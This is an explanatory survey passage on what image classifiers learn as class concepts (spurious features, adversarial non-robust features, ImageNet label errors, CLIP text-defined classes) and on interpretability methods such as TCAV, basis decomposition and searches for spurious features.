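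The fingers are hard to place in the table. Most people would call them spurious because they are not part of the fish, but the link between tench and fingers is not specific to ImageNet, since anglers everywhere take this kind of picture. A classifier that relied on fingers could do well on images from a fishing website and fail completely on images from an underwater camera. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends partly on which images the classifier will be used on.

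### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. In a well-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with greater confidence after researchers added faint noise. The noise looks meaningless, but the error may still reflect what the network learned about gibbons.

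Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often has a great deal to do with it. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature f as any function that gives one number per image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

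where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90 per cent of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If no small change to an image can alter f, the second average is also 0.8. If a small change can flip f on every image, the second average is −1, and f is useful but not robust.

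To find out whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers took training photographs and altered each one slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different, chosen class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

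| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible features there are consistently paired with the wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned from visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifiers must have learned mainly from the invisible changes, and what they learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

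These features are therefore part of the class concept, just as fur is, but a description of "cat" in terms of fur, ears and whiskers leaves them out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on these features, no explanation of the model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how closely non-robust features are related to the classes. They made one set of images containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, then trained several kinds of model on each. They measured how accurately a linear probe could classify images from what each model had learned, as a percentage of the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, training with labels gave 88 per cent for the robust images and 65 per cent for the non-robust ones. Training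 a diffusion model, which learns without labels to remove noise from images, gave 86 and 14 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

That is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features reveal much about cats, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of an account of a classifier trained with labels. Such a classifier can use them whether or not they would help another kind of model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates small patterns that accompany visible features from patterns that are only artefacts of the dataset. The first kind may be easier to interpret than the noise in an adversarial example suggests.

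Some adversarial examples do not involve predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already mentioned such examples, from which a new network could not learn to classify images. A bug is part of the function the network learned but has little to do with how that function classifies ordinary photographs. Non-robust features are also part of the function, but they do affect how it classifies ordinary photographs. Training a new network on the altered images can help distinguish bugs from non-robust features, because the network should learn something useful only from the features.

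*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use non-robust features if they could recognise them. If they would, part of the difference between a network's concept of "gibbon" and ours comes from the limits of human eyesight.

### Labels that overlap or err

A network can also learn something other than what people mean by a word because the labels don't match that meaning. The hand check by ImageNet's makers had put the error rate at 0.3 per cent. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 validation photographs, with suggestions from several AI models, and found that about 12 per cent of the labels were wrong. In total, 1,886 photographs showed nothing from any ImageNet class, and another 4,150 showed something from an ImageNet class but not from the one on the label. A third of all the photographs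 showed objects from more than one class.

Much of the gap probably comes from a stricter standard. According to Kisel and colleagues, the original workers did not see similar classes that might fit a picture better. This particularly affected the labels of animal pictures. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an audit with expert ecologists, found that over 12 per cent of the wildlife photographs were mislabelled, and over 90 per cent in some classes.

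Sometimes the labels replaced a class's original meaning. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs in both classes show sunglasses. Training on these photographs doesn't teach a network to label a fire-starting lens "sunglass", even though that label would be correct by WordNet's definition.

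The tigers mislabelled as "tiger cat" show how labelling errors enter a class concept. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an image-text model, on the training photographs. It classified 23.8 per cent of the "tiger cat" photographs as tigers, which they take as an estimate of the true share. If each class has 1,300 training photographs, about 310 tigers are labelled "tiger cat" and about 1,290 are labelled "tiger". If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the training loss on tiger photographs is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 81 per cent to "tiger" and 19 per cent to "tiger cat", so a network that learns the labels perfectly also learns the error.

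Trained classifiers seem to learn their annotators' labeling habits. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the original labels with their own, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general model that handles text and images, rose by 5.1 percentage points, while EVA-02's rose by only 0.05. This is probably because EVA-02 had learned how ImageNet's annotators used the class names, whereas GPT-5.4 used them more as other people do.

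Annotators can also use the same label differently within one dataset. The training photographs for "canoe" show mostly canoes but also many kayaks, while Kisel and colleagues found only kayaks in the validation photographs. A classifier that had learned the ordinary meaning of "canoe" would therefore fail on those validation photographs.

When a classifier disagrees with a label, the error may be in the label rather than in the classifier's concept. This matters most for collections of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, since wrong labels are one source of the difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 to 44 per cent of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

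### Classes given as a phrase

Image-text models are trained without annotators sorting photographs into a fixed list of classes. With CLIP, the best-known of these models, users supply the class names after training. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it classifies. One network turns the photograph into a list of numbers v, and another turns each class name k into a list t_k of the same length. After scaling, the score for class k is v · t_k, and CLIP picks the class with the highest score.

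The phrase has the same function as an output unit's weights in an ordinary classifier, so changing the phrase changes the class concept. This can cause trouble when a name has two meanings. ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that lifts loads. If the user types only "crane" for both, the two lists are identical, and every photograph gets the same score for both classes.

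Two names for the same thing cause the opposite problem. People now use "laptop" and "notebook" interchangeably for computers, but the words give different lists, so the model treats them as two classes and has to pick one for each photograph. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP classified 36 per cent of ImageNet's "laptop" photographs as laptops and 45 per cent as notebooks.

One advantage of a phrase is that it can be compared with other phrases. Ozdemir and colleagues multiply v and t_k by a matrix whose columns represent descriptive concepts such as "has feathers" or "made of metal". This gives each concept one number for the photograph and one for the class. Multiplying the two numbers for each concept and adding up the products gives a new score. If "has feathers" scores 0.6 for the photograph and 0.5 for the class, it contributes 0.3. The contributions explain the new score exactly,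 but that score only approximates CLIP's own. With the new score, a combined measure of accuracy on the full ImageNet fell from 0.530 to 0.481.

### Does a network have concepts at all?

Any classifier has a class concept in the sense of a rule for what it puts in a class. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule resembles human concepts.

Freiesleben and co-authors argued in 2022 that networks only estimate conditional probabilities, that is, how likely each label is for a given image. The main support for this view is that networks are trained only to do this. In the example above, the ideal output for a tiger assigned 19 per cent to "tiger cat", which makes sense as a statistic about labels but not as a judgement about tigers. Networks also use the effects of a class, or things that merely accompany it, as readily as whatever makes something a member of the class.

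However, conditional probabilities do not determine what a network does with images unlike any in its data. The wolf classifiers estimated the same probabilities for every test photograph but would give different outputs for a husky in the snow. Predicting this difference requires knowing what each classifier responds to. A statistical description also does not rule out a richer one. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, compares the case to the human body, which is biochemically just a very complex molecule but has abilities that simpler molecules lack. Freiesleben later held that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, though not in single units.

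Boge takes the middle position that networks develop "functional concept proxies". A proxy does everything a concept would do within a certain range of tasks, but fails to do so in some task outside that range. Boge sets a modest standard for real concepts so that animals can meet it. A parrot called Alex could answer questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, even for objects it had never seen. This suggests that Alex had a small web of concepts that could combine in new ways. A person can also keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others, as biology students do with "epigenetics".

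Boge doubts that networks have such connections, and cites as evidence a network that generates pictures. Switching off the units that matched trees removed trees from its pictures, so those units functioned as a concept. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and switching them off improved the pictures. Nobody who understood what a bed is would connect beds with violet smudges, so Boge thinks the network had learned correlations between pixels. Adversarial examples also support this view. When researchers added simulated snow to photographs, heavier snowfall hid more of the object but was not generally more likely to cause errors.

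The smudges are weak evidence about classifiers, because a classifier does not have to produce pictures. Experiments by Zhou and Firestone, which Boge discusses, also challenge the argument from adversarial examples. People in these experiments could predict the wrong labels that networks would give to such images, which suggests that the patterns are not always as meaningless as they look. Ilyas and colleagues show that many of the patterns carry real information about the class, even if people cannot see it.

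The missing connections are a more serious objection. A classifier trained only on class labels never had to connect "dog" with "leg" or "animal", so its success at labelling dogs is no evidence that it can. Boge allows that the case for concepts may be stronger for systems that take several kinds of input. Image-text models place "crane" and "has feathers" in one space, but scoring how close two phrases are falls far short of being able to revise one in light of the other.

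In *Empiricism without magic*, Buckner (2018) makes the strongest claim for convolutional networks, that they form genuine abstractions. Buckner calls the process "transformational abstraction". Layer by layer, the network converts images into forms that depend less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or pose. This would explain why these networks succeed at so many tasks and why what they learn for one task is useful for others. Buckner also regards transformational abstraction as the best available model of how brains abstract from experience.

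Boge describes a network outside image recognition that fits this account well. It had to predict a pendulum's future positions from its past ones, after compressing the data into a layer of three units. One unit came to track the pendulum's damping and another the spring constant, the two quantities in the physicists' equation, although the network had received neither. The third unit stayed almost inactive.

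Critics who accept that networks form abstractions can still question what those abstractions represent. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that many attempts to interpret networks assume more about what they represent than anyone has established, which makes the interpretations hard to refute. A network that identifies tench by recognising fingers in any position and any light has formed an abstraction, but not of the fish. Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on photographs they had scrambled in a way that kept the local textures but destroyed the overall shape. People found these much harder to recognise, but the network's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. VGG-16 had learned to ignore much of an object's shape, even though shape is what defines classes such as sweaters and shoes.

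## How a learned class is described

Every description of a class concept is partial, because nobody can inspect the concept in full. The main methods all start from the class's output unit and work back to something a person can look at or name, such as a constructed picture, a list of attributes or a set of image fragments. Some methods use descriptive terms that a researcher chose beforehand, while others derive the terms from the network's activations, and this choice affects what the description can miss.

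### Class pictures

The oldest method constructs an image that gives the class a high score, by applying activation maximization to the class's output unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network trained on ImageNet. They searched for

x* = arg max [o_c(x) − λ‖x‖²]

where o_c(x) is the logit of class c and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large pixel values. Pixel values here are differences from the average training photograph, so the penalty pulls every pixel towards that average unless changing it raises the logit enough. If the logit were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the best image would again be a scaled copy of the weights, and pixels that don't matter to the class would keep their average colour. The class pictures of real networks look similar. As Montavon and colleagues describe them, they are mostly grey,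 with edges and patches of colour in a few places.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's logit because a search can raise the class's probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximizing the probability and got less distinct pictures. In the toy classifier, the ski resort logit, 3s + t + b − 3, is highest when snow, trees and buildings are all fully present, so maximizing it would give a picture with trees, even though trees add more to the forest logit. The probability of "ski resort" depends on the gap between the two logits, 5s − 3t + 2b − 2, so maximizing it would give a picture with snow and buildings but no trees.

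Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty on pixel values with a model of what photographs look like:

x* = arg max [log p(c | x) + log p(x)]

Here p(c | x) is the network's probability for the class and p(x) is the photograph model's estimate of how likely image x is. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so the search looks for the most probable photograph of the class. As with hidden units, the picture partly reflects the photograph model. A model that is too weak may allow pictures that look like nothing in the data, while one too strong can hide the classifier's faults. Montavon and colleagues therefore suggest checking a classifier with a weak model, such as one that only favours natural colours, and using a stronger one to learn about a class the classifier already handles well.

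Class pictures became widely known through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). To make the pictures, they started from random noise and required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their four pictures for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

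The pictures are good evidence that arms raised the dumbbell logit in that network. They don't show whether the network would recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor or call a bare arm a dumbbell. Testing this requires photographs of arms and dumbbells separately.

A single picture is even less informative about a class that takes several forms. Simonyan and colleagues note that different aspects of a class appear together in one of their images, but such an image does not show whether classification requires all of these aspects or whether any one is enough. Suppose the logit for "grocery store" is u + v − 0.5, where u detects rows of produce, v detects a storefront, both run from 0 to 1, and the only other class always has a logit of 0. Either feature alone can then produce the label "grocery store". If the constant is −1.5, both are required. The class picture is the same in the two cases,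 because changing a constant does not change which image has the highest logit.

### Testing a chosen attribute

Someone who already suspects that arms matter can test the suspicion directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a procedure for this called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter for zebras, a researcher does the following:

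1. Collect images of striped things, and random images for comparison.
2. Choose a hidden layer and train a linear probe to separate the activations that the two sets produce. The probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1, form a direction v for stripes.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra logit would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction v. This rate is the directional derivative, ∇o_zebra · v, where ∇o_zebra lists the slope of the logit with respect to each activation.
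4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the rate is positive.

Suppose the rate is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, which gives a score of 0.90. A meaningless direction can score just as high, such as one from a probe trained to separate two sets of random images. Swapping the two sets reverses the direction and turns a score of 0.80 into 0.20, so the scores of such directions average 0.5, although any one of them may be far from it. The scores are most extreme at the last hidden layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. The rate is therefore the same for all 100 photographs, and practically every direction scores either 0 or 1.

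Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. They keep an attribute only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, the attribute "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test removed it. Stripes ranked as the most important attribute for zebras in every case that passed the test.

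With 500 runs, an attribute can pass the test with an average very close to 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is about 0.013, so even an average of 0.54 would pass. All the runs also use the same striped images. If most of these images showed cloth, the probe might learn a direction for cloth, and more runs with new random images would not reveal the problem.

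The score depends only on the sign of each rate, not its size, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose the rate is 0.01 for 90 zebra photographs and −2 for the other ten. The score is 0.90, but the average rate is −0.19, so stripes count against "zebra" on average. In the toy classifier, snow and trees would both score 1.00 for "ski resort", although snow adds three times as much to the logit. Adding trees also makes the network less likely to choose "ski resort", but the score would not show this because the test uses only one class's logit.

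Some results on real networks were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed associations that were not in the labels, including one between women and the class "apron". Kim and colleagues also returned to the dumbbells and, using only 30 pictures per attribute from an image search, found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other attributes they tested.

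The strongest evidence for TCAV comes from networks whose behaviour the researchers could check in another way. The researchers wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption matched the photograph. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which showed how far it had relied on them. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however reliable the captions were, while for cucumbers they sometimes relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. But this was a fairly easy test, because a caption is much easier to separate from a cab than fur is from a cat.

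A medical example shows both a use and a limit of TCAV. A network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, although doctors associate this type of aneurysm with a higher grade. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, and Kim and colleagues connect the two findings. But a positive score for grade 1 means only that aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit. Explaining the error would also require showing that aneurysms raise the grade 2 logit by more.

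### How the example images affect the answer

A probe learns an attribute from whatever images a researcher supplies. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of images matters. They kept the classifier and the method the same and changed the labelled images, known as the probe dataset. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and the probe datasets were ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

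They first used TCAV's procedure to find directions for 32 attributes in each dataset, then compared the two directions for each attribute by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1. The two directions for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.27, and those for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles. The probes worked well on both datasets, so poor training doesn't explain the difference.

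Two different directions can both detect an attribute if several units respond to it. Suppose units A and B are both active whenever a photograph shows rocks. A probe trained on one dataset may rely on A, while a probe trained on the other may rely on B. If the output unit for "canyon" has a weight of 3 on A and 0 on B, the first probe will indicate that rocks matter for canyons and the second that they don't.

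Ramaswamy and colleagues also described classes in a simpler way, without using the network's activations. They fitted a weighted sum of the attributes labelled in each image to predict which class the network would choose. The attributes with the largest weights for three of the classes were:

| Class | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
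| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20K images, which may be why "dog" appears in just one description of a cornfield. Labels for single neurons share this weakness of depending on the dataset. When the researchers used network dissection to label the same 123 neurons with each dataset, 60 received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

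Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the classifier's training data. Such images are sensible for describing how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs, but less helpful for finding spurious features, because they contain the same accidental pairings as the training data. If every image of a tench also includes fingers, the images can't show whether the network responds to the fish or the fingers.

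One method described "bathroom" in terms of toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for these attributes on the activations of another network and found that all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". They take this as a reason to doubt such descriptions, since a network can hardly recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets if toilets are harder to learn.

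That argument works against a literal reading, in which the network first decides whether there is a toilet and then identifies the room. It is weaker against the idea that the network combines several weak signs. If five independent signs are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84 per cent of the time. A bathroom can therefore be easier to recognise than anything in it, even if a toilet is part of the evidence.

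### Dividing up a class's score

TCAV tests one attribute at a time, so it cannot show how much of a class it has left out. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divide the whole class score into named attributes and a remainder. They start from w, the list of weights that connects the last hidden layer to the class's output unit, and write it as

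w = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r

Each q is a direction for one attribute, such as "sofa". Each s is a positive number that gives the attribute's importance for the class, and r is the remainder. Zhou and colleagues found the directions by training probes for 660 objects and parts on about 30,000 labelled images. For each class, a program then adds one attribute at a time, choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most.

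In the toy classifier, the weights for "ski resort" are 3 on snow, 1 on trees and 1 on buildings. If the list of attributes includes snow and trees but not buildings, the method finds 3 × snow + 1 × trees, and the remainder is the weight on buildings. For the snowy village, snow contributes 3 to the logit, trees contribute 0.5 and the remainder contributes 0.5. Adding the constant of −3 gives the logit of 1. The contributions and the constant always add up to the network's actual score, because the unnamed remainder is included.

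For one photograph that a network classified as a living room, walls contributed 24.8 per cent of the score, a sofa 9.3 per cent and a table 6.25 per cent. Other attributes contributed less, and the remainder was 40.2 per cent. Across the scene classes of a ResNet-50, the remainder averaged 65.9 per cent, so most of what this network used to recognise a scene lay outside the 660 attributes. A longer list might reduce the remainder, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it may not fall to zero, since a network can use visual features that match no human concept. These probably include the invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

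The list also includes only attributes that count in favour of a class, because the method does not allow negative importance. An attribute may contribute a lot to a class without distinguishing it from similar classes. For example, walls make the largest named contribution to "living room", but they presumably count towards "bedroom" too.

Comparing networks can still show differences in the concepts they use to recognise the same class. Several networks used "shoe" to recognise a shoe shop, but VGG-16 also used "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet used "glass" and "check-in desk". On one photograph, VGG-16 correctly chose "crosswalk" partly because of evidence for an airplane. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. It is also possible that the description is wrong because the direction labelled "airplane" responds to other things, as many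 labelled units do.

More recently, in *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) approximated the list of numbers that CLIP, an image-text model, computes for a photograph by a weighted sum of its lists for a few phrases. They discarded the remainder altogether and trained a new output layer on the approximation. On ImageNet, the resulting classifier was 84.5 per cent accurate, against 83.9 per cent for a linear probe on CLIP's original numbers. Over 11 datasets, it averaged 87.0 per cent, against 87.4 for the probe.

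The new classifier loses little accuracy, and the phrases account for everything it uses. But it might reach the same accuracy as the old one from different evidence. The choice of phrases makes this more likely, because Gong and colleagues have a language model score the candidate phrases and instruct it to give high scores only to those free of shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This is a reasonable way to build a classifier one can trust, but it would tend to leave out shortcuts that an existing classifier relies on, such as the fingers in the description of a tench.

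### Discovering the parts of a class

Both TCAV and decomposition into named attributes depend on someone thinking of the right attribute. Other methods find recurring parts in the activations first, and the parts are named afterwards. ACE, from 2019, groups fragments of a class's photographs by the activations they produce, then scores each group with TCAV. CRAFT, from 2023, finds parts by matrix factorization and scores them by how much they affect the output.

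The factorization approximates a large table of activations by a sum of a few parts:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one fragment of an image. Each column of W is a part, expressed as a direction in the layer, and U records how strongly each part is present in each fragment. None of the entries may be negative, so parts can add but never cancel. This tends to produce parts that people can recognise, such as a wheel or an ear.

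ACE and CRAFT find the parts first and score them later, so some of the parts may have little to do with the class. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, reverse the order. For each class, they take about 500 images that the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones, because excluding these could hide the reasons for the mistakes. They estimate how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributes to the class's logit, discard the positions that lower it, and give more weight to those that contribute more. They then extract the parts, usually four. To illustrate a part, they search 11.5 million crops of training photographs for those whose activations most resemble it.

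As a check, they stitched together one crop for each part, using only crops that the network did not assign to the class on their own. A ResNet-50 still classified the stitched image correctly for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For "basketball", it had classified two of the four crops as volleyballs, one as a jack-o'-lantern and one as a horizontal bar. It classified the stitched image as a basketball with a probability of 96 per cent. With only two of the crops, which showed a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, the probability was 87 per cent.

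The way a ResNet-50 computes its logits helps explain this. Its last step averages the activations over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, so the logits of a stitched image should be close to the average of the logits of its crops. A class that comes second in every crop can therefore have the highest logit in the stitched image. Suppose that in each crop the winning class has a logit of 8, "basketball" has 7, and the other classes have 0. In the average, "basketball" still has 7, while "volleyball" has 4 and the jack-o'-lantern and the bar have 2 each.

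The experiment is good evidence that the four parts together are enough for the network to choose the class. It doesn't show that the network needs them, or that it relies on them when a basketball is plainly visible in the photograph.

### Why this class and not that one

Describing classes one at a time works poorly when two of them are alike. Herdt and Otero Baguer found almost identical parts for the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, two breeds of sled dog. The stitched image for the malamute failed its test because the network assigned a probability of 42 per cent to "Siberian husky" and 26 per cent to "Alaskan malamute".

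They therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other. They weighted the activations using this classifier instead of the contributions to one class's logit, and extracted four parts as before. The network classified the new stitched image as a malamute with a probability of 81 per cent.

A good explanation of what makes a dog a malamute may be useless for explaining what makes it a malamute rather than a husky. Explaining how a network chooses between classes requires looking at the differences between their scores, and 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. In practice, researchers have to pick the pairs that the network confuses or that they care about.

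### Attaching names to the parts

A part that a program finds may be hard to name and may differ from one image to the next. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) give the example of the class "electric guitar", where one unnamed part can mark the guitar's body in one photograph and its fretboard in another. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, fixes the names before finding the parts.

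For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To locate each phrase in a photograph, a program draws a small red circle at one position after another, and CLIP scores how well each version matches the phrase. These scores replace U in the factorization, so the program only has to find W, the directions that best rebuild the network's activations from the scores. Each direction therefore has a name from the start, and the classifier doesn't change.

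Akash and colleagues compared this with three methods that leave parts unnamed, using a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. They ranked the parts by importance, then measured how quickly the network's prediction recovered as they added the parts back and how quickly it broke down as they removed them. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Adding parts | Removing parts | Names? |
|---|---|---|---|
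| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | Yes |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | No |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | No |

FACE did better at removal, both here and on Places365. Akash and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to use any direction that affects the decision, including ones with no human meaning. If that is right, requiring directions to have names accounts for roughly the whole gap, which is small on this measure. When the researchers let the program choose U freely, accuracy stayed the same but the removal score fell sharply, so the phrases do more than label directions that the program would have found anyway.

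The names are less certain than the scores. A direction called "maple neck" may respond to any guitar neck, whatever the wood. The phrases also come from a language model that is given the class name but no information about the network, so they reflect what people associate with that name. The prompts cover surroundings as well as parts, and the resulting phrases include some such as "crowd in the background". But if "fingers" is missing from the list for "tench", the program still has to rebuild the activations that fingers cause, and it may assign them to whichever phrase fits best.

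### Following a class through the layers

The methods so far describe a class from a single layer, often the last one. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace how the evidence builds over several layers of a ResNet-50. In each layer, they take the activations at individual positions from many photographs, group similar ones, and treat the centre of each group as a concept. They then estimate how much each concept in one layer contributes to each concept in a later layer. These estimates form a graph that runs from colours and textures to the classes.

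In the graph for the house finch, a small bird with red plumage, "red" appears in a lower layer and feeds into concepts such as "bird chest" higher up. The photograph is mostly grey background and contains little red, but the classification depends heavily on red. Other concepts in the graph, such as "round head" and "bird torso", also support similar classes. The graph therefore shows which features the house finch shares with other birds and which distinguish it from them.

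The same technique can help explain an error. The network classified one photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer, a breed of dog. One path led from the lower half of the image through striped legs and a striped face to "tiger cat", but a second path, from the upper half to "boxer", determined the classification.

Like the tree that Cao and colleagues build from neurons, the graph shows steps that a list of attributes leaves out. However, it is built for particular photographs, and the network may reach a class by many routes. The concepts also leave out much of what the layers contain. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the concepts, the error was 37 to 69 per cent of the size of the original activations, depending on the layer. People name the concepts after looking at the ten image regions closest to each one, which carries the same risks as naming a neuron from its top images.

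### Searching every class for spurious features

Most of these studies illustrate a method with a few classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a particularly harmful kind of spurious feature, one that is enough by itself to make a network choose the class when the object is absent.

They distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, a network extends the class to images outside it, as when it classifies an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird. In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but they are more common in the training photographs of fireboats, so networks classify many fountains as fireboats.

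To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues group a class's photographs by the evidence that the network uses. For each training photograph, they multiply every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions to the logit. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which these lists vary most. The logit becomes a sum with one term for each direction:

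o_c(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + constant

For the class "hummingbird", one of these directions corresponds to a bird feeder. About 15 per cent of the class's training photographs show a feeder, and another 15 per cent show part of one. So a feature can become sufficient for a class even though most of the class's photographs lack it.

The next step is to make class pictures again, this time a separate one for each direction. A program starts with a plain grey image and changes it to make α_l(x) as large as possible. The researchers used a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because this method produces meaningless noise with ordinary networks. If the picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful feature.

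For each class, a researcher looked at ten directions and the photographs with the highest values on each, and marked the directions that showed something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs to run the test that the dumbbell pictures had lacked. They searched nine million images for photographs that showed a spurious feature without the object. Four different networks, three of them without special training against small changes, all assigned many of these photographs to the object's class. Some of the photographs showed another ImageNet class, such as bees on a bird feeder, which the networks classified as hummingbirds. These shared mistakes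 suggest that the cause lies mainly in the training photographs.

For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 such photographs each and used them to compare networks. The score is the chance that a network gives a higher probability for the class to a genuine photograph of it than to one that shows only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Network | Training | Score |
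|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | A large mixed collection, then 1,000 classes | 0.919 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet only | 0.943 |

The larger version of ImageNet has classes for some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, so training on it should help a network tell feeders from hummingbirds. Even so, networks trained on it still had difficulty with flagpoles and bookshops. The scores don't show how often a network makes mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers included only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified. Tests with tightly cropped objects suggested that newer classifiers such as EVA-02 also depend on an object's surroundings.

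An earlier search examined single neurons, taking the five in the last hidden layer that contributed most on average to each class, and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The number is higher partly because that search did not require a feature to be sufficient for the class. It still missed the bird feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the network from the earlier search, the top five neurons for "hummingbird" all picked out similar photographs, while the top five directions picked out different groups, including the one with feeders. They also note that 2,048 neurons are shared among 1,000 classes, so the same neuron can represent a proper feature of one class and a spurious feature of another.

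The directions can also miss spurious features, because they capture how a class's photographs differ from their average. If every photograph of a tench showed fingers, the fingers would be part of the average and might not appear in any direction. A search based on average contributions would be more likely to find them. Both searches rely on people to recognise a feature as spurious, so neither can identify spurious features that people cannot see.

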